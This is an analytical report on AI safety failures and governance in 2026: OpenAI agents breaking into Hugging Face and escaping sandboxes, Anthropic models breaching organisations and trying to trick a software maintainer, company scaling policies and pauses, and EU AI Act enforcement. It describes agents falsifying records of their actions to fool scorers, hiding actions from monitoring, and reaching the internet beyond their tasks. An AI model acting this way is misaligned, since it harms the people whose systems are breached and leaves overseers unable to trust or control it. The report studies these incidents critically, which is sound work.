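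On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had taken over and blocked the route they had used. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents got back on the internet by another route within 47 hours of the rebuilt service coming online. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not yet grasped that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The Comet airliner was similarly repaired and put back in service in March 1954 before anyone had found the real fault.

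Small failures gave warning at least three times, as the reassuring argument predicts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) faults OpenAI for missing some of these signs and not acting on others. OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The delay also made the danger worse. OpenAI trained the research prototype during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet were open. Agents that cheated or probed the systems beneath their task sometimes earned a reward, which taught the model to do it more. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that such probing had increased as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. The missing safeguard therefore helped the behaviour develop, an effect that a calculation based on doubling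 times leaves out because it treats the growth of capability as independent of the safeguard. This account of the training comes only from OpenAI, because the terms of METR's investigation excluded training.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct, but used it mainly on models that wrote code for its staff and not on research like this. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is made with hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

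Containment took longer to fix. OpenAI still lacked a reliable barrier on 20 September, when another of its most advanced models got out of a sandbox. That was 117 days after agents first reached the internet through the service, on 26 May.

### Why the safeguards built for release did not help

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July disclosure that the filters it puts on its products were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. Testing a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about how dangerous it would be if someone got past the refusals. The novice trial in biology ran without classifiers for the same reason. But this means that a developer tests for dangerous abilities when the model has the fewest restraints, and depends on the sandbox to contain it.

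OpenAI also never planned to sell the research prototype, so it did not have to do the work of making the model safe for customers.

After the break-in, OpenAI tested whether its product safeguards would have made a difference. When the models ran with the instructions and software from its coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, come from the company whose safeguards are in question, and concern conduct it already knew to look for. If they hold up, OpenAI had protections that would probably have prevented the attack but used them only where customers had access to the model.

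Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, say the problem is common. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Chan says that models inside AI companies have often had little safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thinks this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but doesn't name any. He also doubts that the safety tests companies publish before a release reflect how they have been using the model themselves.

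Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to calling the incident an AI going rogue. In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), he says that people decided to switch the safeguards off and that the system followed the instructions in its prompt. He is right that people are responsible, but his claim that the system followed its instructions fits the evidence less well, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and their own reasoning described the attack as out of bounds.

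This affects how to measure safeguards' lead over capabilities, because a model has its capabilities before the company releases it. A filter that is ready on release day may be in time to protect customers but weeks or months too late to protect everyone whose computers the model can reach during training and testing.

### The cases that nobody noticed

The Hugging Face break-in was an unusually favourable case because the company caught the intruders itself. When the affected organisation did not raise the alarm, the news took far longer to become public.

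| Incident | When it happened | Developer's first known report to those affected or the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI models gain access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | About 3 months or more for the earliest |

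Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so its systems hold data that people particularly want to keep private. The blogger thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, lists the case among the disclosures that OpenAI made piecemeal after its first report. OpenAI knew about the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company therefore took between 10 and 40 days to report the access after learning of it, on top of the six weeks or more that passed before it knew. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI reported the connection on the day it found it.

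Anthropic's three breaches also happened during tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company had set up the tests incorrectly and that they dated back to April. According to Gioino, the models ran without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Anthropic is one of the two developers whose filters FAR.AI could not break in July, so a developer that protects its products well may still not protect its laboratory tests well. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

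The false tip was much less serious. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) says that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and that the model filled in a form about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The police site's ordinary spam filter, built for a different purpose, caught the message, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

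People discovered other cases only by searching old records. On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations about its models' activity. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* says they included governments and universities, and cites press reports that the US departments of Commerce and Education were affected. Some models had got past access controls, and others had filled public wiki pages with messages to one another, which the owners then had to clean up. Three days later, the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried and apparently failed to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It found the attempts consistent with other activity by OpenAI's agents but could not firmly attribute them. The Canadian government saw no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

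Most of these incidents did little damage, so the long delays in finding them mattered less. But a developer that takes three months to find a minor intrusion may take as long to find a serious one that the victim has missed. The list also contains only the cases that somebody found. According to thezvi, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents between them by late September.

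### A learning process or a last warning?

Several facts about the break-in support the optimists. The harm was limited, and Hugging Face recovered. OpenAI named itself as the culprit within a day of finding out, and the public had two long reports within six weeks of the attack, whereas Lord Cohen's report on the Comet airliner came more than a year after the Elba crash. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue. The company now expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It has since paused training more than once and held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Even thezvi, who calls OpenAI's conduct before the break-in highly negligent, thinks it has behaved much more responsibly since.

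Some people think there is little to learn from the break-in. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* collects their arguments: OpenAI had turned off the usual guardrails, it may just have built a poor sandbox, and AI systems have been cheating on tests for years. The author accepts much of this but thinks it misses the point that a misaligned AI went rogue. That seems right, because a better sandbox might have held these agents but would not have changed what they tried to do. OpenAI also believed its sandbox was highly isolated.

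One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, is much gloomier and calls the attack "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". People could study this attack and recover from it, which might not be true of a worse one. It was unusually easy to study because the agents set out their plans in plain language on a message board that OpenAI could copy, and METR read their reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts.

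Even so, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsification.

There were also more incidents. The September escape happened less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent a repeat. In October, Anthropic disclosed that during an AISI test that summer, Mythos 5 had tried to trick a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic found the model very hard to divert once it had started, even though the company had told it that real people were involved. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

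Both readings fit the facts, and they disagree mainly about whether the learning is fast enough. The evidence so far favours the pessimists. OpenAI learned a lot between May and September, but about models it had already replaced or was about to replace, and the next one still got out. In the optimists' favour, after each failure so far the company has been able to stop the model and look for the cause.

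How much anyone learns from the break-in will depend on the quality of the investigations. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove any non-public information. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise. METR could not run the research prototype and had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs. It also says it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

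One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as America's National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. METR itself has asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders trace misconduct to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's remedy would work. Such an investigation could take months.

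Public authorities have started to use stronger powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incidents. ITWeb reports that he and more than 20 other state attorneys general have also called on Congress to regulate large AI models urgently. A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over evidence that METR could only request, but it can't stop the company from running a model. The British government grounded the Comet airliner by withdrawing its certificate, but in the United States a company needs no certificate to run an unreleased model on its own computers. OpenAI itself therefore decided to stop on 25 July and could decide when to start again.

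## Company promises to stop at a threshold

Years before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote rules about when they would stop. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind adopted similar rules.

All three companies make the same kind of promise. Each names a capability that would be dangerous, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon, and treats the point at which a model acquires it as a safety threshold. The company tests its models as it develops them. If a model reaches the threshold, the company can't go further until matching safeguards are in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development as a common feature of such policies.

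A company's promise to stop at a threshold seems to resolve the evidence dilemma, because nobody has to forecast when a danger will arrive or wait for an accident.

### How the two policies work

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to set those requirements once it knew more about the models that would need them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advance beyond the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep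 the risk acceptable.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards are needed.

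### What has to go right

A company's promise to stop at a threshold works only if a test detects the capability in time, engineers can build the safeguard, and the company is willing to wait for it.

In the post that announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

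When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached the threshold, it acted as if the model had, and so began using its biology filters in May 2025. This is a good rule as long as the safeguards are affordable, and Anthropic says these were. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and hardly anyone was persuaded when it could say only that it couldn't rule out that a model had reached one.

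Timing is also a problem because a model must exist before anyone can test it. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum outline of the 2023 version, OpenAI planned to test at least every time it doubled effective training compute, a measure of the computing power that goes into a model. Between two tests, a model could cross a threshold and keep training in an environment built for a weaker model. The outline's author also hoped that OpenAI would lower its thresholds so that models would trigger them sooner.

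Some safeguards may be beyond any single company. In a report cited by Anthropic, the research organisation RAND concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's parameters was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to wait for such security might wait for years while its competitors continued developing AI.

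### Anthropic withdraws the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic now publishes a list of measures it will take regardless of what other developers do, and a more ambitious list that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

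Competition was a large part of the reason. Firstpost quotes Anthropic as blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument is that if one careful developer stops and the others don't, the same dangerous models get built anyway, and the people who worried about them have less influence.

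Anthropic could have technically kept its old promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. It says it considered this and decided that doing so would betray the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for changing the rule openly.

Critics answered that the promise was supposed to hold under competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity points out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers made no similar commitments. The insider concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy says Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some observers now consider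 all such commitments worthless, and asks why any other developer should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

The insider is probably right about what the policy said, but the critics are right that the promise was weak. Several developers have been within months of one another in capability for years, so a commitment that lapses when competitors won't match it would lapse under normal industry conditions. Anthropic rewrote the policy before any model had reached the higher levels, so nobody will find out whether the company would have paused under the earlier version.

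### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI faced the choice less than six months later, while testing GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, in the first week of August 2026. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

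A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and ordered monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent.

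OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's code engine that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate exercise led by experts, it wrote a web page that could take over the computer of anyone who opened it in a well-protected browser.

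Two days after the confirmation, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Everyone else got Astra with filters, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these could interrupt even work unrelated to security.

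The release came 27 days after the first suspicion, and OpenAI justified it with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The classifiers still had to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, with the hardest tasks and tempting systems to attack nearby. Sol went after those systems in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had just spent weeks studying the problem.

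OpenAI can plausibly argue that it mostly kept its promise, since it found the capability before release, stopped some work and added safeguards.

 

But the framework calls for safeguards during development at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not extend monitoring to every use of Astra with tools until 7 August. Astra must have had the capability before the tests revealed it, so the safeguard lagged the capability by at least a few days and perhaps weeks. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the remaining risk was small enough.

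### The pauses of 2026

Astra's rating was only one of several reasons why OpenAI held back work that summer and autumn.

| What OpenAI held back | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of its latest models | After the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks later |
| Work with Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | 7 August | Resumed piece by piece |
| Its largest planned training run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
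| Training of its most capable models | About 20 September | 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Still on hold on 18 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these pauses were very expensive and delayed research. It estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI's willingness to accept these burdens suggests that it cares about more than speed.

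The September pause began 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under stricter requirements, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training after an 11-day pause.

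OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published findings from a trial review earlier in the year, including a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified the fixes.

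OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for a different reason. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Critical level measures only what a model can do, not how it behaves, so the threshold did not require OpenAI to hold the model back.

Of these decisions, only the one on 7 August came directly from a threshold test. Accidents or bad conduct prompted most of the others. The thresholds were supposed to make companies stop before something went wrong, but in 2026 OpenAI mostly stopped afterwards.

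### Why neither company will wait alone

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that has reached a threshold, and neither has finished the safeguards. Each company can wait or continue. The table gives each company's score for every outcome, and a higher score is better for that company.

| | B waits | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A goes on** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

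Each company does best, scoring 3, when both wait, because they share the market and nobody releases a dangerous model. But if B goes on, A scores 0 by waiting and 1 by going on, so A goes on too. B reasons the same way. Both can end up with 1 instead of 3, even though neither is reckless.

A's best choice depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to B waiting. If A waits, its expected score is 3*p*. If A goes on, its expected score is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Waiting is better when 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, or when *p* is above one half. If going on alone became more profitable and scored 2.8 instead of 2, A would need to be more than 83 per cent sure that B would wait. If it scored 4, A would do better to go on, whatever B did.

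More companies make this harder. Suppose A has five rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of waiting, and A benefits from waiting only if all five wait too. The chance that all five wait is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. That is barely enough to justify waiting with the scores in the table, and far too low in the case that requires 83 per cent.

Real companies are less rigid than this. OpenAI did wait alone, for 11 days in September and for at least seven weeks with GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic kept releasing models. It could do so partly because it still had other products to sell. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which went only to vetted customers at first, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Companies will evidently accept a short delay on their own, but nobody has shown that one would accept a delay of a year.

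### Attempts to make waiting mutual

There are two ways to get the companies in the example to wait. They can give one another good reason to believe that they are all waiting, which raises *p*, or somebody can punish a company that continues alone, which lowers its score for continuing.

Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and to give evaluators the same access as employees.

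Seventeen days later, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty beyond some embarrassment.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the agreements support its commitments under the accord. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

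That is real access, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, they may talk only to certain staff, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, says he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. Balesni has reason to be critical of his former employer, but the published terms support his main point. For the two-company problem, the missing compliance check matters most, because without it Anthropic can't become more confident that OpenAI is waiting.

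Others oppose making any company wait. Trump has rejected what he calls "overly burdensome regulation". Jensen Huang wants faster progress on AI safety but opposes restricting AI over harms that have not yet happened. A more careful objection is that the leading companies would lose most of their advantage if they stopped for half a year and the makers of open models did not, because open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by only a few months in 2026. Defenders would also go without better tools during the pause, though they could spend those months repairing flaws that today's models can already find. Whether a pause helps depends heavily on who joins it, and Mark Walker, a technology analyst quoted by ITWeb, thinks competition between countries as well as companies makes common safeguards hard to achieve.

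Anthropic's own position is awkward. Amodei calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which a company adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. This has worked to some extent, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the Responsible Scaling Policy. But thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, which encourages everyone else to race too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including a comment from Anthropic after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". If every company believes that, each will see almost no value in waiting alone, as in the example.

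Amodei replied to Calvin by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos. thezvi accepts that the costs were real but thinks circumstances forced some of those choices.

### Where the promises stood by December

Both of OpenAI's training pauses had ended by 18 November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published that day, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

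In August, OpenAI said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its new procedures put more weight on training. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. It wants these documents to become safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but admits that AI is not yet understood well enough to make such rigorous arguments. Since November, OpenAI has required an approved safety case for every research job that involves agents. A central system enforces this requirement and can cut off a job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it (Raj, *Stopped in 35 secs*, 2026). OpenAI has also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

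These rules address the weakness that Astra and the Hugging Face break-in exposed, because they apply before a model is finished. But people have to enforce them, and it is unclear how many are left to do so. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, but no court has yet tested those claims.

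Anthropic has kept revising its policy too. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision makes sense when the science is changing, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments. The roadmap goals are easier to check. In October, for example, Anthropic reported that it had met one of them nearly three months early by building an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biology filters.

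In November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its safety policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written Swedish article, repeats this report but is thin evidence for what Anthropic actually did. It also cites a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemning Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

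That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. A law could penalize a company that keeps going when others stop, which neither the accord nor the company policies can do.

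## The European Union's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the maker of a general-purpose AI model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. The dates of the steps in between are public, so we can measure how long this safeguard took.

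### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that chooses among job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It had no separate rules for models that can do many different things.

Nineteen months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. A chatbot that can write poems, computer programs and letters has no single purpose, so it didn't fit the scheme. National governments had already been discussing general-purpose systems, and the European Parliament proposed stricter duties in June 2023. The final compromise reached in December 2023 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Developers whose models may pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure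 the models and report serious incidents.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | | GPT-3 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 1 year 7 months | GPT-3.5 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on duties for general-purpose models | 2 years 8 months | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
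| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4 years 3 months | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 6 years 7 months | Unknown |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside other products begin | 7 years 3 months | Unknown |

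Enforcement began 44 months after ChatGPT's release. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled every seven months during that time, it grew nearly 80-fold.

The last two dates in the table are postponed deadlines. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for systems inside products such as medical devices and lifts a year later. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, but many of these standards were still unfinished, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. The Commission had also missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, and several countries had not yet named an authority to enforce the rules. The EU took eight months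 to pass the postponement, which came into force six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked how developers secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models already on sale. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent a second set of requests on 29 August to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

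OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November, almost four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it sent both companies specific questions about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

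The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. Early in December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) notes that the Commission had not yet fined anyone.

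Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and the AI Office has few people to do it. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

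The AI Act's duty to reduce the risk of losing control of a model began eleven months before the Hugging Face break-in, but the power to enforce it began 22 days afterwards. The duty did not prevent the attack, so in this case the Act came too late.

### Why laws arrive late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

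In 2021 hardly any business depended on chatbots, so lawmakers could have set almost any terms for them, but they didn't know they needed to. By late 2023 they did know, but France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules on the underlying models, partly to protect young European developers such as the French company Mistral. The Act kept binding rules despite these objections, but it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code.

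Legal scholars call the difference in speed between technology and law the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, helped popularise the term in a 2011 book. Technology can keep accelerating, while parliaments, courts and agencies need about as long as before to consult, draft, vote and hear appeals. AI agents, for example, could do very little when negotiators settled the Act. In guidance written before August 2026, the European Commission still described its regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary", and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

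Faster lawmaking would help with the pacing problem, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much proof to wait for, which is the question behind the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma". The EU faced a version of this question when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, with a final deadline, but Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) explains. The Commission's plan would have spared companies from following rules before anyone had worked out how to test compliance, but it would also have made the start of protection uncertain. Fixed dates remove that uncertainty, even if the standards turn out to be poor or late.

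The EU required developers to address loss of control when there was little evidence of the risk and many people still considered it science fiction. This was a year before the incidents of 2026. The break-in showed that the risk was real, but it did not show that the EU's requirements would reduce it.

### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think institutions have much more time than these dates suggest. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes between the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, so a sudden improvement in models does not mean an equally sudden increase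 in danger.

History gives them some support. Factory owners could buy electric power in the 1880s but gained little from it for nearly 40 years, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Developers have spent over two decades on self-driving cars because each round of testing on real roads has to stay small enough to be safe. The two researchers also reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods.

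Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is a large part of the reason. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators can require caution where buyers lack it. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same kind of learning with AI and think governments should regulate dangerous new uses as they appear.

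The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it adopts a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Developers can be bold too. After Elon Musk's company xAI updated its chatbot Grok in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and people kept using it.

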